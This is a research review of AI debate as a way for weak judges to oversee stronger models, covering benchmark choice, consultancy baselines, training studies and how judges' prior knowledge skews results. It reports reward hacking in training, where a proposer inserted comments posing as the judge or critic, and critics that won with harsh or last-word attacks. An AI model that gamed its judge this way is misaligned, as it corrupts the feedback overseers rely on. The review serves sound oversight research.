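In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried and abandoned several question sets. Their models had already saturated two sets of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves), the first ARC-AGI set and the programming set HumanEval+. Two more programming sets, BigCodeBench and APPS, and the mathematics set OMNI-Math had too many wrong labels. They kept 976 problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 in ARC-AGI-2. An update in June 2026 added about 740 mathematics problems from AnswerBench-IMO, OlymMATH-Hard and UCMO. They corrected many of the AnswerBench-IMO labels themselves.

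Dropping saturated test sets is sensible, because an experiment on them would need very many problems to detect an effect. But it also removes the tasks on which a critic is most likely to do harm, because the proposer makes few mistakes for the critic to catch. The results therefore apply to problems that the strong model often gets wrong, and they may overstate the value of debate on an ordinary mix of easy and hard problems.

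The label filter matters more, because debate had performed poorly in an earlier round of experiments on BigCodeBench. Judges who heard a debate accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to errors in the tests. One task asks for every date in a range, including the first and last days, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test only passes code that gives nine. Both debaters wrote code that gives ten, the judge accepted it, and the scorer counted the judge's decision as a mistake. An automated review of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 646 (57%).

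Faulty tests probably explain part of the reversal, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. Suppose the judge accepted every valid solution that a faulty test had failed. About 86% of the failing solutions would then have to be valid for the judge's acceptance rate on truly wrong ones to be 30% rather than 90%. That is possible, since faulty tests are more common among failures than among tasks in general, but it is well above 57%. Elasky and colleagues have since repaired the set, so repeating the debates on the new version would test their explanation directly.

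A filter for clean labels also favours clear-cut questions. In the nine-set study, half of the failed TruthfulQA debates that the researchers examined depended on ambiguous wording, and this filter would probably have removed questions like those.

### The gain depends on the baseline

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with two forms of open consultancy. In each pairing, one strong model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the proposer's solution is correct. In full consultancy, the consultant writes a solution and then defends it over several turns. In the answer-only version, the judge reads only the solution. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 after debate and debate's lead over each form of consultancy.

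| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Lead over full consultancy | Lead over answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | +0.140 | +0.187 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | +0.157 | +0.152 |
| CodeContests+ | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | +0.140 | +0.172 |
| CodeContests+ | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| CodeContests+ | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | −0.002 | +0.010 |
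| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | +0.155 | +0.049 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | +0.064 | −0.004 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | +0.034 | −0.050 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate outperforms full consultancy in five of the eight cases: both pairs on ARC-AGI-2, the larger Qwen pair on code and on mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. Compared with the answer-only baseline, the three large gains on ARC-AGI-2 and code remain, but the larger Qwen pair's gain on mathematics shrinks by two thirds and the gpt-oss gain disappears.

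The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights, are the most instructive case because the same pair worked on both code and mathematics. Debate made no measurable difference on code. On mathematics, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with full consultancy, but it scored 0.750 when it only read the solution. Debate beat full consultancy only because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse, so its lead is not evidence that these models can debate mathematics more usefully than code.

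On mathematics, the consultant's defence lowered macro-F1 for all three pairs, by between 0.068 and 0.106. On code and logic, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.012 to a gain of 0.047. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that, with their less capable models, full consultancy produced far more false agreement than the other formats. The loss may be largest on mathematics because a fluent derivation can hide a wrong step, whereas a judge can test a program's defence by tracing the program on an input. The change of task affected debate's ranking mainly by making consultancy perform worse.

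The size of the mathematics gains also depends on the measure. For the larger Qwen pair, debate leads full consultancy by 0.155 in macro-F1, 2.5 points in accuracy and 6.3 points in balanced accuracy. For the gpt-oss pair, it leads by 5.0 points in accuracy and 5.8 points in balanced accuracy. The Qwen pair gains more than the gpt-oss pair in macro-F1 and balanced accuracy but less in accuracy.

The study's May preprint leaves mathematics out of its main experiments on the grounds that the answer key covers only the final answer. In one pilot debate, the proposer had the right answer, but the critic accepted without proof the claim that the whole solution depended on. Under the key, a judge's acceptance here counts as a success, although nobody had checked the argument. In another pilot debate, on an OlymMATH-Hard problem, the critic approved a wrong answer of 300. This is weaker evidence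 against the key, because the key did expose the error. The problem in the first debate applies just as much to the mathematics results in the June update.

### Instructions and amount of text

The judge's instructions also affected the consultancy baseline. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example for itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed both instructions and two related passages for the larger Qwen pair on code, consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. The sceptical instructions seem to have led the judge to overrule correct solutions when it had no critic to consult. Debate's lead fell to 0.073, which the researchers treat as the more robust estimate. With the simpler instructions and a judge as large as the debaters, the lead was 0.019 and no longer statistically significant.

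With gpt-oss as the judge, simpler instructions lowered scores in all formats, partly because the judge more often wrote verdicts that the scoring program could not read.

Another possible explanation for debate's lead is that the judge has more text. To test this, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants who worked independently. On code, adding the second consultant brought no measurable gain for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 0.056 for the smaller one, so a second consultant does not replace a critic.

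### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge also checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Models found checking easier than solving in every pair in the preprint. The strong models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems and classified between 76% and 91% of the solutions correctly. But this was not enough to give the critics much to offer their judges on code, where the gpt-oss critic classified solutions slightly less accurately than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic led its judge by only 0.7 points.

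To see whether judges were checking claims, the researchers looked at correct verdicts for signs that the judge had itself worked through the problem. For the three successful pairs on code and logic, they found such signs in at least 91% of these verdicts after a full debate. For gpt-oss on code, the share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%.

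This evidence cannot separate the effects of the two requirements, because both held for the three successful pairs and both failed for the other two. There is also reason to doubt that the successful judges were really checking. When the critic was wrong, the larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466, a bigger drop than for either of the unsuccessful judges. Elasky and colleagues warn against comparing the pairs this way, since critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but they also suspect that the judges mostly accept the critic's verdict without checking it. Consistent with this, judges in the successful pairs who had seen the critic's case ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so even a judge that writes out a derivation may be following the critic.

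If judges mostly adopt the critic's verdict, debate improves the judge's accuracy on a task by roughly as much as the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions. This would explain the gpt-oss results on mathematics, where the judge did about as well with the answer alone as with a debate. It would also make debate's benefit easy to predict, and the researchers recommend measuring the critic's advantage on the intended kind of task before using debate. But measuring it requires solutions with known labels, which are missing in the cases where oversight matters most.

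Judges also failed in different ways on different tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, most errors came from adopting the proposer's view of the puzzle, which a rival interpretation of the grids might correct. On CodeContests+, most errors came from taking shortcuts, and correcting these requires tracing the program more carefully.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening. In the preprint's successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. Both sides see the solution and the critic's stance before the first round begins, so Elasky and colleagues count everything after that as rebuttal.

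### Whether a critic who may agree is a debater

In a comment on the June post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was not adversarial debate. The critic reasons about the solution, picks its own stance and shows both sides the reasons for its choice. He thought this looked like a "scaffolded grader", a model that grades answers with some extra steps around it. He argued that oversight research has to test systems that are trying to win.

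Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and called the format collaborative. They defended letting the critic choose its stance as a way to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. They also described a reward scheme for future training. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose when they are wrong, and neither gains or loses when they are right. The researchers want to test this scheme alongside a purely competitive one.

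Given this objection, the results are good evidence that a second opinion from a strong, cooperative model can help a weaker judge on code and logic, but little evidence about a critic that would benefit from misleading the judge. The proposed reward scheme also needs someone to notice when the proposer and critic are both wrong. This is easy on a task with an answer key, but without one the weak judge would have to notice the error with no critic to help, which is the situation debate was supposed to improve.

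### Grade-school arithmetic

Several debate experiments have used GSM8K and reached different results, so its questions alone cannot explain any of them. In a 2024 trial, researchers turned 100 of its problems into two-option questions by having models write wrong answers and supporting arguments. Seven models debated, and four of them, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, also served as judges after a single turn. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge alone. Debaters that won more often did not lead to more accurate verdicts.

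In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a later version of the same project's code and found the opposite on both points. The judge did better with debate than alone, and stronger debaters gave the judge more reason to favour the truth, but stronger consultants did not.

The later experiment differed from the earlier one in several ways. It used a single judge, GPT-4o mini, and allowed longer exchanges. It scored the probabilities the judge stated instead of the answer the judge chose, so a gain in confidence could change the score even if the verdict stayed the same. Two of its five agent set-ups also had the calculator.

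Converting the later scores into probabilities makes the two experiments look less contradictory. The judge alone gave the right answer a probability of about 0.81 on average, and simultaneous debate raised this to about 0.85. Another judge or another sample could remove a four-point difference measured on 100 easy problems.

In the 2025 experiment, neither the number of turns nor whether debaters spoke in sequence or at the same time made a significant difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that, under the theory of debate, longer exchanges should help only on harder problems, so GSM8K may be too simple to show a benefit.

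### A cheap stand-in for training

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. A protocol that works well on a fixed set of transcripts may fail once the debaters have adapted to the judge.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this pressure without training any models. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model scored every combination. The researchers then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it always submitted the best-scoring of, say, ten solutions. The main experiments cost roughly $500 a question and cover only 28 questions, drawn from ARC-AGI-1, LiveCodeBench and miniF2F-Lean. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. miniF2F-Lean consists of mathematical statements that need proofs in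 the formal language Lean, and a program can check those proofs.

Without a critic, picking the solutions that the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on LiveCodeBench, where the judge rewarded persuasive wrong answers. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on Lean. The researchers also tested giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as a debate would have used. Debate was better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

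The models, judge and procedure were the same throughout, so this is unusually direct evidence that the task can reverse a ranking of protocols. The samples are very small, although the general pattern reappeared with other debaters and judges. Sonnet solved each of the main questions less than 60% of the time, and a second sample of 30, drawn at random from questions it sometimes but not always solved, showed the same trends. Elasky and colleagues had rejected ARC-AGI-1 as saturated. Arcadia Alignment could use it because it switched off the model's reasoning and looked for questions with room for improvement, so whether a set is saturated depends on how researchers run the models.

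Choosing the critic's most effective critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any task. If this also held in training, developers could use a fixed critic instead of training two opponents.

### Training with a debate

Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters on questions with two given answers, so training could improve how a model argued but not which answer it found. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write its own solutions. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts supply the reward. The study has the same first author as the nine-set study.

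The trained model is comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is a fixed copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition with numerical answers. The judge can solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The trained model starts slightly below that rate and soon exceeds it.

In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, Bob, a second copy of the same model, writes a critique before the judge votes, of up to 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. If Alice's reward is *r*, Bob's is 1 − *r*. Another run rewards Alice directly for matching the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit.

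To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It can be written in terms of Youden's J as

J × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))),

where *c* is the share of solutions that are correct and *q* the share the judge accepts. The coefficient therefore depends somewhat on how many problems the model solves. In this study the effect is small. A judge who accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 70% of wrong ones scores 0.62 if the model solves 65% of the problems and 0.60 if it solves 75%. A steady fall in the coefficient must come mostly from the judge getting worse.

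In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable, and her accuracy peaked and then dropped. She learned to insert comments made to look as if the judge or Bob had written them. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is truly higher than the baseline's at 99.87%, but they admit that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more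 important than the two-point gain.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so she changed less per step than in the baseline. A baseline with equally slow training would show how much this matters. Slower training probably does not explain everything, since it would not obviously produce a higher peak on its own, and Alice did not develop the same impersonation habit in debate.

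Bob did not become the honest critic the researchers had asked for. In most runs, they instructed him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. He found real gaps in her arguments, but he also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In the format that Elasky and colleagues use, a critic who is free to agree may likewise stop agreeing once training rewards it for winning.

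Without the word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because their length swayed the judge. But the limit can also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate with a rebuttal from Alice then beat debate without one, which beat the baseline. With the normal judge, the rebuttal had not helped. Arcadia Alignment's judge also gave its score without reasoning first, which may partly explain why rebuttals helped on two of Arcadia's tasks but not with the reasoning judges of Elasky and colleagues.

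The results conflict with Arcadia Alignment's on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. The methods differ as well as the tasks. Picking the best of several samples on one question cannot produce a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A critic that adapts may be most useful against such tricks.

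### A second training study and an easier task

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B debaters on the harder levels of MATH, an older set of competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose under every protocol. With this weak judge, accuracy under debate ended up between accuracy under consultancy and accuracy under training on the answer key. When a copy of the debaters' model judged instead, the protocols were hard to tell apart because that judge was nearly perfect at the start. The published curves come from a single run of each protocol.

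Here the judge became less reliable during debate training. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree at first and then attack the proposer in its last speech, when no reply was possible. The proposer could still improve because training depends on which solutions score higher, so even a judge that rejects most correct solutions gives a useful signal if it rejects wrong ones more often.

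Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues to the task. They argue that the Qwen models had largely saturated MATH, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken the models by limiting their reasoning to 768 tokens. This criticism is fair about accuracy, since a model with little left to learn cannot show much benefit from a better protocol. But it explains the harsh critiques less convincingly, because Bob also overpowered the judge on the harder problems until Kenton and colleagues limited how much he could write. The word limit may account for more of the difference than the choice of problems does.

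The amount of training material also matters. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, everything happened faster, including reward hacking, and the results generalized less well to new problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, a small or repetitive task set will make any protocol that relies on a judge look more vulnerable.

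### Why training studies need answer keys

These studies use the answer key to check whether a higher reward means that the model is solving more problems. Only the runs that set the upper limit give the key to the judge or use it to reward the debaters. For example, if the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the model solves 73% of the problems, the average reward is about 0.77. If the model later solves only 65% but has learned to get 80% of its wrong solutions accepted, the average reward rises to about 0.90. The reward would rise by the same amount if the judge stayed as reliable as before and the model solved 92% of the problems, so the reward alone does not show whether the model has improved.

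The proposer's win rate in a debate has the same limitation. It can stay level because neither side is learning or because both are improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues had to match earlier versions of Alice and Bob against later ones to tell which was happening, and even these matches show only who wins, not whether the winning answers are true.

Researchers often use tasks that a program can check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou chose verifiable tasks that require reasoning over long texts for an experiment with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Without an answer key, a developer could not tell when to stop training the baseline before its accuracy falls, so a protocol that stays near its peak accuracy is valuable even if that peak is hardly higher than the baseline's.

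In mathematics, the answer key also makes the judge's work harder in one respect, because the judge has to rule on the final answer alone. Unlike a failing input, which proves that a program is wrong, a flawed step does not prove that a final answer is wrong. Even after a critic finds a real mistake in the reasoning, the judge may therefore have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues think this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that pointing out one bad step should be enough.

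## What the judge already knows or believes

A judge may already know the answer to a factual question and so not need the debate, or it may start with a firm opinion that is wrong. How prior knowledge affects a ranking of protocols depends on whether the judge, the debaters or both have it.

### When the judge remembers the answers

Suppose a protocol raises a judge's accuracy by 12 points on questions the judge has never seen, and the judge remembers the answers to 60% of the test questions. If the judge keeps every remembered answer, the protocol can help only on the other 40%, so the measured gain is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points. In general, if the judge remembers a share *m* of the answers, a gain of *g* shrinks to (1 − *m*)*g*.

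This dilution shrinks every protocol's gain by the same factor, so it cannot reverse a ranking, but it makes differences harder to detect. When researchers run two protocols on the same questions, the judge gives the same verdict under both on every question it remembers. Only about 51 of 128 questions can then show a difference, so the researchers need 2.5 times as many questions for the same precision.

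The ranking of protocols can change if a protocol leads the judge to abandon correct answers it remembers. In a hypothetical comparison, protocol A adds 12 points of accuracy on unfamiliar questions but makes the judge abandon 10% of the answers it remembers, while protocol B adds 8 points and makes it abandon 2%. With a judge that remembers nothing, A leads by 4 points. With one that remembers 60% of the answers, A lowers overall accuracy by 1.2 points and B raises it by 2.0. B leads whenever the judge remembers more than a third of the answers. Replacing the judge with a newer model could therefore reverse a published ranking, even if the questions and protocols stay the same.

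A model's training data may include only the source of a question, as with QuALITY's stories and BoolQ's Wikipedia facts, or both the question and its answer, as with MMLU's practice exams. Experts wrote new questions for GPQA, but later models may have been trained on the published set.

The debate experiments give only indirect evidence of how much any judge remembered. Khan and colleagues' model judges did no better than chance on QuALITY without the story, but those models date from 2023 and 2024, and later models' training data may include the dataset. A model can score highly on MMLU or GPQA by reasoning or by recall. Comparing its score with its score on new questions of similar difficulty would help distinguish the two.

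A judge may already know the facts behind a newly written question. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims, so no model could have memorised an answer key. Model judges still chose the true claim about 80% of the time before any debate. The researchers think the underlying facts were probably in the training data.

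### When the debaters remember them

Debates on hard science questions are meant to test whether a judge can follow the arguments of debaters who reason better than the judge does. If the honest debater remembers the answer, it may instead build an argument backwards from the conclusion, and the judge then has to decide whether to believe a report of a fact. The debater's advantage is now recall rather than reasoning. This resembles the information gap in QuALITY, except that there is no text to check quotations against.

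Using questions familiar to the debaters can favour debate when the experimenters assign the answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. If this also applies to remembered facts, the honest debater has an advantage on familiar questions that it may not have on new ones. However, the study measured persuasion on subjective questions, and the paper describes its method of measuring the models' beliefs as relatively weak.

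When the AI system chooses its own answer, recall helps open consultancy more than debate. Suppose the judge accepts everything a consultant proposes, but in debate keeps 90% of right proposals and rejects half of the wrong ones. If the system solves 60% of the questions, consultancy scores 60% and debate 74%. If it also recalls the answers to half of the questions it could not solve, consultancy scores 80% and debate 82%. If recall raises the system's accuracy to 90%, consultancy leads by 90% to 86%, although the judge is no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Recall also means the system makes fewer mistakes that can be used to test oversight.

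### What the usual control misses

Researchers usually control for the judge's prior knowledge with direct answering, in which the judge answers without the protocol, and they credit the protocol only with the improvement over that score. This removes knowledge that the judge can produce on demand, but it does not show how the judge reached its unaided score. On questions with two options, a judge who remembers 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 80% on average, the same as a judge who works out every question and is right 80% of the time. A protocol could affect these two judges very differently.

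A score near 50% is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. A judge who remembers a share *m* of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of 0.5 + *m*/2. With 128 questions, the 95% interval around 50% is about plus or minus 9 points, so a judge who scores 50% could still remember about a sixth of the answers. Correct and mistaken beliefs can also cancel out in the average. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people were right 41% of the time before the debate, but the figure was 62% for those who held a true general belief about the topic and 20% for those who held a false one.

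The control also misses answers that the judge remembers only during the debate. Suppose a judge recalls 30% of the answers when it sees the bare question, and another 20% once a debater mentions a name or a date. If it guesses the rest and is right half the time, its score rises from 65% to 75% even if it never weighs an argument. A researcher relying on the control would credit all ten points to debate. The control also tests only the judge, so it doesn't measure what the debaters remember.

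Asking the same judge before and after the debate partly solves the problem, because it shows which answers changed and in which direction. But a judge who has committed to an answer may defend it, and some judges would change their minds when asked again even without a debate. Measuring how often that happens would require a control group that answers twice without seeing one.

### A hundred claims about little-known technologies

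Carro and colleagues used this before-and-after design. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including mirror molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of specific claims for each. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false claim is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable.

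Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't, and then between the two specific claims. After reading three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, most chose between the specific claims again. The debaters had to argue consistently with a general statement and could not concede. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one cited Concorde and the other replied that nobody can ban something that does not exist. The researchers kept the groups with true and false general beliefs roughly equal in size, partly by randomly removing responses from the larger group.

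The 507 participants took part in five experiments: consultancy, debate, debate followed by a question about a different claim on the same topic, and two versions in which participants discussed the debate before giving a final answer. The table compares participants in the first two experiments with the model judges that received no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns are derived from the number of answers that changed.

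| Judge and protocol | Verdicts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 92 | 41.30% | 57.61% | 35% | 11% |
| People, consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 198 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 198 | 92.93% | 95.96% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 196 | 91.84% | 91.33% | 63% | 6% |
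| GPT-4o, debate | 198 | 86.36% | 84.85% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 190 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 18% | 10% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy (*p* = 0.028), while the change under consultancy was not significant. Consultants corrected at least as large a share of people's wrong answers as debaters did, but they also persuaded people to abandon 44% of their right answers, four times the share lost in debates. People became more confident under both protocols, especially under consultancy, where accuracy did not improve.

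The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which exaggerates debate's lead. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points and consultancy lowered it by 2.5, a difference of 19 points. If both groups had started at consultancy's 51.25% and changed their answers at the rates in the table, debate would have gained about 12 points and the difference would have been 14. If both had started at debate's 41.3%, consultancy would have gained 6 points and the difference would have been 10. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24.

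The two discussion experiments provide better evidence that debate helped, because their participants also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one experiment and 3.8 points in the other. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16. This estimate is more reliable than the headline 16 points, which comes from the group with the lowest starting accuracy.

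### Why people gained and most models did not

Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved significantly (*p* = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not quite significantly (*p* = 0.068). The other three models in the table did not change significantly. The study's title contrasts people with weaker models, but the people started at 41% and these models at 85% or more, so the models had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

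The rates in the table allow a rough correction for this. If people had started at Claude Sonnet 4's 85% accuracy and changed their answers at the same rates, they would have lost about 4 points. With the rates from all 324 people, they would have lost about 8, which is more than Claude Sonnet 4 lost. If the models had started at the human 41%, Claude Sonnet 4 would have gained about 6 points and GPT-5.2 about 25. On this calculation, starting accuracy explains much of the contrast, and correcting for it could reverse the contrast for some models.

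The calculation assumes that the rates do not depend on the starting point, which is doubtful. The few mistakes of a well-informed judge may be unusually hard to correct, which would make these repair rates too low for a judge who starts out ignorant. The rates also come from only 14 to 30 initial wrong verdicts per model, and each claim counts about twice because the researchers ran every debate in both argument orders.

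The results for small open models are harder to explain this way. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B started between 68% and 74%, low enough that people with the rates in the table would have gained slightly. All three lost 10 to 25 points of accuracy, although only Gemma's loss was significant. One cause was the order of the arguments. After the debate, Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Both models' judgments depended more on the order of the arguments than on their content, and a lower starting score would not have changed that.

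Carro and colleagues also tried to lower the models' starting accuracy by telling half the judges to hold the false general belief. This brought average accuracy to 50–54% for the five larger models. Debate then raised accuracy significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%), but changed it by less than two points for the other three. GPT-5.2 gained one point, far less than expected from its rates without an induced belief.

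This result may not count against the starting-accuracy explanation, because being told to hold a false belief differs from not knowing the answer. The prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction. The researchers acknowledge this and suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why it helped people, who had never heard many of these facts.

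For Claude Sonnet 4, the induced beliefs were enough to decide which protocol came first:

| Claude Sonnet 4's induced belief | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92.0% → 75.0% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

Debate pushed each group further towards its induced belief, while consultancy pulled both towards the middle. With equal numbers in each group, the protocols' final accuracies are within three points of each other. If more than about 59% of the judges held the false belief, consultancy would have the higher final accuracy. With a smaller share, debate would. An experimenter who does not measure the judges' beliefs would see only the average accuracy across both groups.

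### Judges with firm opinions

People had weak beliefs about most of these technologies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which many people feel strongly, using 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19 from a fact-checked dataset. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, with access to reference sources, so the debaters also had an information advantage.

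Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each protocol had 448 sessions, but the sessions are not independent because each person judged several claims.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered accuracy for mainstream judges and raised it for sceptics, so final accuracy was higher under debate than under consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues use these gaps to report that debate helped mainstream judges most, but a direct test of whether the protocol's effect depended on belief was not significant (*p*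 = 0.13).

The harm to mainstream judges came largely from consultants who argued for false claims. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it in only 39.5% of sessions when such a consultant contradicted them, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust established sources are also quicker to trust an AI system that cites them, though the study did not test this.

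Both groups began with almost the same accuracy, so judges' general opinions about the pandemic did little to predict whether they would be right on a particular claim. Confidence in the specific answer is a better measure of a firm belief. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, 50.0% with moderate confidence and 33.3% with high confidence. Its lead over consultancy in final accuracy also shrank as confidence rose, from 20 points to 10 and then 7. Debate will therefore tend to show a smaller advantage on questions people feel sure about than on questions where they are guessing.

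The study also used model judges. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debate when it judged as itself. It scored 78.5% when it played people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew those details. Rahman and colleagues think such judges are promising for supervising advanced models. However, GPT-4o may have seen these public claims in training, and without each judge's accuracy before the debate, a high final score could reflect knowledge as easily as good judgement.

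### Knowing what the system thinks

A judge can also have beliefs about the AI system, and these may matter more than beliefs about the subject. In their 2022 sandwiching study, Bowman and colleagues let people question an imperfect assistant about MMLU questions and about QuALITY stories that they had little time to read. On both sets, people with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. This seemed to show that even simple conversation lets a person get more from a model than the model produces by itself.

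Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest another explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. For example, suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers on the other 60%, the pair scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%, which is 12 points above the model, without the person evaluating any arguments. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy adds only 2 points. The gain comes from knowledge that the model lacks, so it shrinks as models improve.

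Their evidence is that people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant answered MMLU questions correctly less often, both in the original data and in a replication. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. It also does not explain the gain on QuALITY, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge.

They then ran an experiment on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions with help from a GPT-3.5 model whose own answer was right on exactly three of them. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. Bowman and colleagues had found the opposite, with assisted people doing better than the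 model alone. Removing the judge's independent knowledge is a likely reason for the difference, though the models and participants also differed.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, which resembles a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did better on the quarter of questions where the model's own answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. In an experiment with assigned answers, where the consultant is wrong half the time, the same benefit would add twice as much to overall accuracy.

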